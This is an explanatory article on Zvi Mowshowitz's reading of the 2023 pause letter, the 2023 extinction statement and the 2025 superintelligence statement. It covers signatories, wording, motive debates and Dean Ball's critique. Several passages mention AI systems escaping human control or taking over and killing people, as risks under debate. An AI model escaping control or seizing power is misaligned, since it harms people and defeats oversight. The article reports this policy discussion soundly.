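# Zvi Mowshowitz on the 2023 AI extinction statement and the 2025 superintelligence statement

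## The author and the three public statements

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers new artificial intelligence (AI) models, the conduct of the companies that build them, proposed laws, and the dispute over whether the technology could end in catastrophe. He previously wrote about how governments handled the Covid-19 pandemic. He is among the more alarmed participants in the dispute over AI. The danger he sees comes from superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, an October 2025 post, that if anyone builds it, probably everyone on the planet "literally dies". He would accept some risk, but he thinks nobody should build such a system until the chances of that outcome and of people losing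 control over the future are both very low, and he thinks they are nowhere near that now.

Researchers had worried about machines of this kind for decades, mostly with little public notice. Between March 2023 and October 2025, two non-profit organisations published three texts about them and invited others to sign. Mowshowitz declined to sign the first but signed the other two. He was glad at the time that the first existed, though he later withdrew that judgement.

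### The three texts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, organised the first statement, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that same month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The statement also called on policymakers to take measures including new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power,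 legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The pause letter, which is several hundred words long, also argues for its position. It quotes OpenAI's remark that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used to build them, and responds, "That point is now."

The institute dates the letter 22 March 2023, but it became public on 29 March, according to DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023). Kahn (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures that day in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Musk and Wozniak drew the headlines. The scientists who signed included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The early count may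 be unreliable because the organisers at first added names without checking them. The list briefly included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures. The technology news site The Decoder judged that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed, in a single 22-word sentence, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They placed it beside other dangers to whole societies, and named pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

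Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed by the day of release. They included the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. Professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. CAIS had confirmed each name by email or personal contact, and so avoided the trouble the Future of Life Institute had in March.

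Altman's signature on the extinction statement puzzled some reporters. He had faulted the pause letter for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement hardly contained more nuance. The most likely explanation is that the statement didn't call for a pause, so it didn't need to specify where one should apply. Each added clause gives some potential signatory a reason to refuse, and CAIS had cut almost all such clauses. As a result, a signature shows very little about which measures the signatory would support.

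The Future of Life Institute also released the third text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, although the institute's own list of open letters gives the date as 22 September. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". A short paragraph of context above the call defines superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

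That wording is close to the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It sets a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI roughly as capable as people across most cognitive work. The institute's press release for the launch, which its site now dates to 2026, set a lower bar. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defined superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, and left out "significantly". A system that narrowly beat every human at two thirds of such tasks would be prohibited under the press release's definition but not under the statement's, which is the one people signed.

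Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak all signed the 2025 statement. Its new supporters included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed in 2023, are not among the leading names the institute published. The institute could cite researchers from their companies, but the executives it named came from elsewhere.

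Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at release. Members of the public then joined, and the Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 the same day and almost 65,000 in its next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Its last dated figure is more than 120,000 in November 2025, from *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025). During 2026 the institute's website has shown an undated count of 134,015.

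These totals measure something different from the 350 names of May 2023. Roose was counting people who worked in AI, whereas anyone with an email address could add to the later figure. Some signatures also arrived in bulk. When the count stood at 71,390, it included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

### What the signatories claimed and what they wanted

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
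|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody can reliably control | AI carries a risk of human extinction that deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | Leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, which has raised concerns up to and including extinction |
| Request | A pause of at least six months, beginning at once | Global priority for reducing the risk, with no policy attached | A prohibition until two conditions hold, with no mechanism attached |
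| Addressee | All AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories fail to act | Nobody in particular | Nobody by name, though only governments can prohibit |

The three statements give extinction different prominence. The body of the pause letter never uses the word, and instead raises concerns about propaganda, the loss of jobs, and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Extinction is the entire subject of the May 2023 statement. The October 2025 statement lists it last among worries that begin with people losing their economic usefulness, and the list is in the context paragraph, outside the sentence that makes the demand. Someone who thought extinction far-fetched could therefore sign the superintelligence statement out of concern for jobs or civil liberties, but could not sign the extinction statement on those terms.

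Signatories of the 2023 statement committed themselves to less than the publicity suggested. CAIS headlined its press release with a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement itself ranks reducing the risk alongside preventing nuclear war, and contains no estimate of how likely or how near the danger is. A person who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign in good faith, as could one who put it at one in two.

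The pause letter makes by far the most exact request of the three. It gives a starting date, a minimum length, a threshold (anything more powerful than GPT-4) and a fallback. The superintelligence statement leaves all such details open. It does not name a body to declare that scientists have reached consensus, or specify what share of scientists would make that consensus broad, or how to measure public buy-in. It also leaves room for disagreement about what kind of demand it makes. The institute's newsletter told readers that they were signing "to Ban the Development of Superintelligence". Russell, in a comment printed in the institute's own press release, wrote that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The two descriptions can be reconciled if one thinks that adequate measures are within reach, but for a signatory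 who doubts that, a prohibition with this condition is a ban of unknown length.

Mowshowitz places the superintelligence statement "in between" the extinction statement and the pause letter because its signatories prescribe more than a priority but do not ask anyone to pause now or to stop building ordinary AI. The Center for AI Safety ordered the three in much the same way in its newsletter. It described the extinction statement as an attempt to establish consensus about risk, the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame, and the superintelligence statement as combining consensus with a call for action.

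The ordering holds for how specific the request is and how soon it would take effect, but not for how much the signatories ultimately want. The pause letter asked for at least six months, which is a short time, and turned to governments only as a second resort. A legal prohibition with no end date is a stronger measure, and a signatory who cared mainly about the powers of the state might well rank the 2025 text as the most demanding of the three. The prohibition is narrower in scope, however, because it covers only systems that would surpass everybody at nearly everything, while the pause would have stopped every training run above the level of GPT-4.

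Both organisers have since gone further. In March 2026 a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a longer list of principles. Its clause on superintelligence, as it appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the two conditions almost word for word, but requires consensus that development *can* be done safely, where the 2025 statement required consensus that it *will* be. The new wording is easier to satisfy, since scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that companies in a hurry would use it. CAIS, whose 2023 sentence proposed no policy, has promised to deliver to lawmakers the signatures on Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 petition led by popular video creators for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

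### Common knowledge and the Overton window

CAIS and the Future of Life Institute described the purpose of their short statements in nearly identical terms. CAIS wanted its 2023 statement "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures had come to take some of the gravest risks of advanced AI seriously. The Future of Life Institute used the same phrase in 2025 about experts and public figures "who oppose a rush to superintelligence".

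In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Suppose ten colleagues each privately think the Monday meeting is a waste of time, but each believes the other nine value it, so nobody proposes dropping it. If someone then tells each of them in private that all the others are bored too, all ten know the truth, but none can be sure the rest have heard it, and whoever speaks first still risks looking lazy. If instead one of them complains aloud at the meeting and the other nine nod, everyone sees that everyone else agrees. It is then safe to propose cancelling the meeting, even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

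A public list of signatures lets each signatory see the other names and assume that colleagues, journalists and officials see them too. CAIS observed that people found it "difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest risks, and its press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. On that account, the belief was already widespread, but people lacked assurance that they could admit to it and still be taken seriously.

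The signatures make the signers' opinions common knowledge, though only among people who follow such news. The 2023 list shows that Hinton and Altman regard extinction from AI as a risk worth a global effort, but no number of signatures can settle whether they are right. The 2025 total of 134,015 is also a poor guide to success by the institute's own standard, because its stated aim concerned experts and public figures, who make up a small part of the signers.

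When announcing the extinction statement, its organisers also said they hoped it would bring the risk of extinction from AI further into the Overton window, the range of positions that people can hold in public without others dismissing them as absurd or extreme. For example, a demand to ban smoking on aircraft would have sounded extreme in 1960, whereas today a demand to allow it again would. The window can move without any change in the law, and it usually moves before the law does.

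The two ideas are close, but one can have either without the other. Common knowledge concerns what people know about one another's beliefs, while the window concerns what they can say without losing their standing. Everyone in a profession may know that half its members hold some view and still consider it rude to mention. The organisers were counting on the signatories' identities to turn common knowledge into a wider window, because a fear of extinction is harder to dismiss as science fiction when the people building the technology have signed their names to it.

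## His reading of the May 2023 extinction statement

Mowshowitz signed the extinction statement, although his name was not yet on the public list when he wrote about it that week. He led his fourteenth weekly round-up of AI news with the statement, calling it "one very good sentence". He wrote that it gave him hope that at least some people were ready to admit to a problem.

### The signatories, the press and the White House

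The signatories who impressed him most were building the technology, so nobody could attribute their warning to ignorance of AI. "The call is very much coming from inside the house," he wrote. Besides the heads of the three leading laboratories, he listed Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI, Shane Legg of DeepMind, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and a member of Congress, Ted Lieu.

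He also quoted Peter Hartree, who thought it unprecedented for a chief executive to say that his own company's activities might kill everyone, and said three had just done so. Hartree's paraphrase goes further than the statement, which is about AI in general. Any of the executives could have signed it believing that the danger lay mainly with less careful competitors. Still, signing made their concern public. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced such concerns only in private.

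Mowshowitz was also pleased with the press coverage. CNN put the statement on its front page, the *New York Times* put the risk of extinction in its headline, and he thought both had focused on "exactly the right thing". He was struck that "no one laughed" when a reporter raised the subject at the White House.

People had laughed two months earlier, at a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, the day after the pause letter became public. According to The American Presidency Project's transcript, a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the letter. He then read out an expert's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and added, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. When he asked whether the idea was as crazy as it sounded, she referred him to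 a "comprehensive process" already under way. The room laughed three more times before she thanked him for the drama and moved on. Fox News, in *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, named the reporter as Peter Doocy and the expert as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considered a six-month pause far too little.

On 30 May, a reporter whom Jean-Pierre addressed as Peter, apparently Doocy again, asked whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war and pandemics. Jean-Pierre answered that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the government had to mitigate its risks before seizing its opportunities. The American Presidency Project's transcript records no laughter during the exchange. The next day, according to the same source, National Security Council spokesman John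 Kirby told another reporter that "we're taking this extremely seriously".

The signatures may not fully explain the change in tone. In March, Doocy jokingly quoted one man who predicted near-certain death. The May question was a sober one about what a group of experts had said about a risk. The official position also changed less than the tone. Jean-Pierre had already said in March that the government was taking the matter "very seriously", and in May she did not say whether Biden agreed with the experts. She also attributed the new statement to Elon Musk, who had not signed it.

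### The wording

The economist Garett Jones admired the sentence as careful and slightly "Straussian", after the philosopher Leo Strauss, who thought some authors hide a second meaning for attentive readers. Jones pointed out that "mitigating" a risk is a modest goal, since halving a small risk would count. He added that pandemics and nuclear war can have a wide range of outcomes, so comparing AI risk to them leaves the scale of the harm vague.

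Mowshowitz thought Jones was reading a claim into the comparison that wasn't there. In his view, the signatories meant that AI belonged with other very bad things and had not said that the results would be similar. They had described the result as "extinction", a word he considered "not at all ambiguous about outcomes". The grammar supports him, since the statement compares the risks' priority rather than their outcomes.

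At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, had read the statement more as Jones did. He wrote on his blog soon afterwards that he had focused on the comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". Mowshowitz had expected such misreadings. Daniel Eth, who also writes about AI risk, had suggested that people worried about AI would eventually say they meant literal extinction if others kept telling them they must be speaking metaphorically. Mowshowitz predicted that even this would not stop the others.

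The word also leaves open how extinction would happen. CAIS's list of dangers ranged from AI-designed chemical weapons to synthetic minds that escape human control, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Someone who feared terrorists with a capable chatbot could therefore sign the same statement as someone who, like Mowshowitz, feared the AI itself.

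Mowshowitz accepted Jones's reading of "mitigating" and thought it helped his own case. He agreed that the word allows for a very small risk, but wrote that "the low end of plausible will do," since a person can think extinction worth preventing without thinking it likely.

An example, with figures that neither man used, shows why. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 percent, and some set of precautions would halve it. With eight billion people alive, that reduction of half a percentage point saves 0.005 × 8,000,000,000 = 40 million lives in expectation. This figure is an average over possible futures. In 99 cases out of 100, everyone would have survived anyway, and in the remaining case everyone's life is at stake. The calculation counts only people now alive. It also leaves out what would be given up to take the precautions, so it supports taking the risk seriously but doesn't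 show that any particular measure is worthwhile.

Arguments that multiply a small probability by an enormous loss have a bad reputation in philosophy because of a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however low you put the probability that he is honest, he can name a reward so large that the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. Handing it over would be foolish, so something must be wrong with relying on expected value when the probability is tiny and based only on the stranger's word.

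Mowshowitz wrote that even the low end of plausible estimates for AI is "most certainly not" in this territory. He did not explain why, but the reason is probably that 1 percent is an ordinary probability, and people routinely insure against risks of that size. *Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2024), argues at length that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price noted that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and offered this as a very crude upper limit on the risk to accept from a technology that threatens the species. A 1 percent risk is 100,000 times higher. He granted that the mugging objection is reasonable where probabilities are tiny, but wrote that the probabilities people in the field assign to an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". In one survey of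 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to outcomes such as human extinction.

Such estimates are judgements that don't rest on any record of past extinctions, and a sceptic may think the true figure is one in a billion. Price answers that the sceptic then needs grounds for being that certain, which is a high standard when leading scientists disagree. This seems right, and it means the comparison with the mugger fails on evidence as well as on size, because the mugger's victim has only his word, while people worried about AI can point to arguments that others can examine.

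George McGowan had a simpler explanation for the cautious wording. He thought the sentence was the strongest one all the important signatories would accept, so its strength depended on whoever had the lowest estimate of the risk. If one indispensable signatory puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and the rest put it at 30 percent, the text has to suit the first. The mild wording therefore shows little about what most of them believed. Hendrycks told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message, which suggests that disagreement about remedies also mattered. The organisers also had some choice over which signatories they needed. They went ahead without anyone from Meta's leadership, and a text that Meta would sign might have been even weaker.

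Mowshowitz proposed his own hidden meaning for the statement, that the world is also doing too little about pandemics and nuclear war, and he strongly endorsed it. If so, giving AI the same priority as those dangers is a fairly modest request.

### Suspicions about motive

Some supporters hoped the list of names would end personal attacks. Liron Shapira announced that the era of character assassination was over. Mowshowitz replied that it "won't end while humans live" and collected a page of examples.

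Several critics suspected regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules for their own benefit. Large companies can afford licences and audits that might keep small rivals out of the market. The former congressman Denver Riggleman summed up the statement as "Let's regulate so WE can dominate", and doubted that the chief executives would halt development while waiting for legislation. Beff Jezos, a pseudonymous advocate of faster AI development, first called the petition pure status signalling. Igor Kurganov objected that this was an odd thing to say of people like Hassabis, Legg and Musk. Jezos replied that they all owned large shares of the leading AI firms and wanted to stop others from catching up.

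Mowshowitz called Jezos's charge "blatantly untrue" but gave no figures for what anyone owned. The charge is certainly false of the list as a whole, since most signatories were academics. It is harder to dismiss for the executives, who had an obvious interest in their companies' success whatever shares they held. Mowshowitz replied sarcastically to Riggleman that the signatories were so crafty that they had not mentioned regulation at all. The statement does not mention it, but Altman had asked the Senate for regulation that same month and supported government licences for makers of the largest models. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, whom the Los Angeles Times quoted, also complained that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to the executives' calls for rules they could help to write.

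Others called the statement marketing, reasoning that a product that might end the world must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suggested that the statement's lack of detail had attracted laboratory leaders because it talked up their technology without limiting what they might do. Nate Silver thought this sort of theory sounded wise only "two glasses of chardonnay into a dinner party", and Dylan Matthews mocked the idea of raising money by announcing that one's company might cause human extinction. David Marcus replied to Silver that if AI is that powerful, winning the race to build it requires enormous investment. Neither Silver's joke nor Matthews's addresses this point, that people can become more afraid of AI and more eager to fund it at the same time.

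Haydn Belfield had a better answer to the theory that the statement was an industry advertisement. He counted more than 250 university professors among the signatories, roughly seven in ten of the just over 350 names on the list at release. The professors had no products to promote and no business model to protect. His count refutes the theory, though it doesn't show why the other signatories joined.

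The critics also often used ridicule in place of argument. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted the linguist Emily Bender comparing the signatories to a Scooby-Doo villain who should be unmasked. Bender's complaints about what they were hiding, including data theft and heavy energy use, were serious, but in making the joke she assumed the bad faith she needed to prove. Goudarzi herself asked a harder question, which was why people who feared a technology this much would keep building it.

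Sincere people can have reasons to do so. Katja Grace, in an article for *Time* that Mowshowitz quoted in the same issue, imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person in the crowd reasons that sprinting may break the ice, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go first. He wants the riches, but he is also afraid, and his fear gives him an argument for running.

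Mowshowitz was too quick to dismiss this possibility when he discussed the law professor Ryan Calo. Calo granted that many signatories were sincere but argued that the warning served their companies, a combination Mowshowitz found amusing. But both can be true, just as a dentist can sincerely believe that you need a crown and also profit from fitting it. The profit is a reason to get a second opinion, and Belfield's 250 professors come close to providing one.

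### Distraction from present harms

Calo's main objection was that the statement drew attention to a far-fetched scenario in which a machine somehow "wakes up". He argued that guarding against this would cost the companies little, while dealing with AI's immediate effects on labour, privacy and the environment would be expensive. Mowshowitz answered that he would love to prevent extinction at a price of approximately zero. He has the stronger argument here, because serious prevention might mean stopping the companies' most valuable work. Calo is right, however, that signing the statement cost almost nothing, and the signatories committed themselves to nothing further.

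The organisers acknowledged a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" in their preamble, which DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the statement, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings but still hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly American and partly British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants in the first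 study rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

As intended, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction charge depends on how the headlines affected views of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

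| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The P values give the likelihood that chance alone would produce an effect that large, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42 drop in the impact rating, which just misses that threshold and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

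Mowshowitz welcomed the result as "rather definitive" in his 2025 post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He added that the extinction headlines seemed clearly to increase concern about immediate harms. That goes further than the numbers support, since only one of the increases holds after the correction.

The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, whereas much of the original worry was about politics, specifically which problems legislators take up and which groups they listen to. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguished these two kinds of distraction in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted. He said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He thought that political distraction had not materialised either, and that since Biden's 2023 executive order on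 AI, people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

### From persuasion to action

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on pressing global problems, concluded from that week's events that fears of extinction from AI had "largely won the public debate". He wrote that people who shared those fears should spend less time arguing with "a rump of skeptics" and more time working out solutions and putting them into practice. He compared the arguing to hassling climate sceptics on Twitter when one could be developing green energy. If the effort failed, he expected it would be because people hadn't turned public support into useful work.

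Mowshowitz thought Wiblin had declared victory too early, and agreed with Eth that the struggle never ends. He still liked the practical advice. Although he did not think people were worried enough yet, he argued that the next hour or dollar should go to "harnessing worry" and reducing the danger, because explaining the danger once more would now achieve less.

Later research supports his caution about Wiblin's claim, but also suggests that worry about extinction is hard to turn into action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. People may well believe that AI could end humanity and still be more willing to act for their children's safety.

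## His reading of the October 2025 superintelligence statement

Mowshowitz signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement and read it narrowly. In his post on the statement, he took it to mean, roughly, that society should not let anyone take an action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence", at least under anything like present conditions. A proximate cause produces a result directly, so the training run that yields a superintelligence would count, but the factory that made the chips for that run would not.

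Mowshowitz did not think the statement's wording was perfect. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have written something different but signed to avoid the narcissism of small differences, and Mowshowitz said the same of himself.

### How his reading differs from the text

Mowshowitz's rule is stricter than the statement's text in one respect. It would cover a company that denied developing superintelligence and said it was only training a better assistant, if the training run had a substantial chance of producing superintelligence anyway. A ban on "the development of superintelligence" might not cover that company.

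The prohibition is also easier to lift under his reading. The text keeps it in place until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably. Mowshowitz would let a developer go ahead after making "a strong case" that this was wise, or at least not insane. Suppose a company persuades most experts that the chance of disaster is one in a million, but 60 percent of voters still object because they expect to lose their jobs. The company could proceed under his reading but not under the text he signed.

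He also wrote that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that, as with most other things, people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thinks they should accept some risk because not building it has big downsides too. This fits the statement's word "safely" well enough, since people call flying safe although planes sometimes crash. His reading differs from the text mainly in leaving out the public's veto.

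That omission matters because the burden of proof was his biggest worry about the pause letter. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (March 2023), he described it as "not so far from a de facto ban". The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Mowshowitz objected that this standard brought job losses into a test that should be about survival, and that no new technology with widespread effects on society could ever meet such a standard. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how anyone would know it was safe to resume, Mowshowitz answered that he would want highly robust checks, though not mathematical proof, showing that existential risk was acceptably low.

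His standard of acceptable risk therefore dates from 2023, and signing the 2025 statement was mostly consistent with it. He had also complained in 2023 that people who wanted a ban should say so openly, which the 2025 signatories did. The public buy-in condition is harder to reconcile with his earlier view, because voters can withhold their support for any reason, including fear for their jobs.

A commenter on the October post asked whether any technology had ever met such conditions, and listed fire, the printing press, cars and mobile phones. The commenter expected the statement to serve as an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. Mowshowitz had said something similar about the pause letter.

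The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a similar point with a parody that called for a prohibition on supercolliders until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that they would not create a black hole that swallowed the universe. Mowshowitz replied in a weekly round-up that this was exactly what had happened, since physicists had reached that consensus first and Congress had given its support. He added that if scientists did not agree a collider was safe in this respect, nobody should be free to build it, even with private money.

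He is right that the conditions are reasonable when the danger is plausible, but the example also shows why they may be hard to meet for AI. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had struck the Earth for billions of years at higher energies than any collider could reach, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Public support can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. In 1993 Congress cancelled a partly built American supercollider, mainly because of its cost.

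### Dean Ball's objection

The most developed criticism came from Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

Ball asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it, the Marketing AI Institute reported in *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. He argued that if somebody has to build it and private companies may not, governments must create a "sanctioned venue and institution" for the work. The institution would have to be global, because a ban in one country would leave the others free to continue. A consortium of governments, which already have "militaries, police, and a monopoly on legitimate violence", would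 therefore have sole control of a technology more powerful than any before it. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", although he did not think the existing race between a few private laboratories was ideal either.

Later in 2025 Dean Ball debated the statement with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on Liron Shapira's podcast. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball also argued that superintelligence would be hard to define in law. He expected that by about 2030 an AI system would have largely solved mathematics, compressed a century of progress in some sciences into a decade or less, and surpassed everyone at coding and legal reasoning, without threatening to take over. He thought any legal definition of superintelligence would probably cover this system too. In practice, he said, legislators would allow GPT-6 and ban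 GPT-7 because it seemed too scary.

He also doubted that a regulator would consider only the danger Tegmark feared. He would not worry much if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the justices to vote no unanimously. But he thought a board with union representatives and other interested parties might block a beneficial model because it threatened jobs. The statement's condition of public buy-in resembles the board more than the court, so his objection has some force.

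Ball most feared tyranny. He described a state in which a few people control the decisive tool of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has very little practical power. He thought that licensing AI could make this much more likely. He put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent, whereas Tegmark put the chance of losing control, without regulation, at over 90 percent. Introducing The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast, *Superintelligence*, the podcaster Nathan Labenz noted that Ball later said he had made up his figure on the spot because he considered the concept unserious. Anyone who thinks the danger is that remote will see a powerful global body as a terrible trade-off, while someone with Mowshowitz's expectations may accept it reluctantly.

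Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz objected that Krishnan was treating a refusal to build superintelligence as a refusal to build any AI, even though Krishnan did not expect AGI any time soon. If he was right about that, companies could keep building AI for years without breaking the prohibition. His label makes sense only if one shares Ball's worry that legislators would set the threshold for superintelligence too low.

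### The replies to Ball

The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent. He argued that they create common knowledge that people care about something, and that specific plans can come later. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about the form a ban would take, and asked why even a ban of that form would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball accepted that the campaign to abolish slavery was a reasonable comparison, and said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to a ban "until proven safe". "I don't understand how existing research could really proceed," he wrote. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was a compromise to attract people like Ball. Mowshowitz agreed with Kokotajlo and doubted that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent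 ban.

Ball's preference is less strange than they made it sound. Under a permanent ban, nobody needs a sanctioned place to build and test a superintelligence, whereas a conditional ban requires someone to supply evidence that its conditions have been met. But governments would still have to stop people everywhere from building the technology, so a permanent ban would remove only one of the two sources of concentrated power that Ball feared.

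Another respondent, whom Mowshowitz calls only Simeon, argued that societies already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. He thought developers could prove safety before building, and that other arrangements would be far safer and far less centralised than the one Ball imagined. Mowshowitz's view that proof is impossible weakens Simeon's claim about proving safety. It also makes Ball's question about evidence more pressing, since a developer who cannot offer proof needs another way to show that the risk is low.

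Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, in which people rightly called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz added that they had not defined "ban" either. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. Mowshowitz was not convinced that the difference in difficulty was relevant.

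Tegmark's comparison with child labour shows that a demand can be legitimate before anyone has settled its terms. But a ban on child labour protects a country's own children even if its neighbours do nothing, while a country that bans superintelligence may gain little if a neighbour builds one. The comparison does not address Ball's fear of a global authority, which comes from this difference.

In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said that a law would not need to define superintelligence. Legislators could list unacceptable harms, such as the overthrow of the government, and require companies to show independent experts that the risk was small enough. He said that American regulators already ask builders of nuclear reactors to show that they expect less than one meltdown in 10,000 years, and leave the design to them. This is a good answer to the problem of definition. But Ball observed that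 Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime instead of a ban, and remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. Tegmark, the statement's most prominent defender, had, like Mowshowitz, described a requirement that developers could meet without strong public support.

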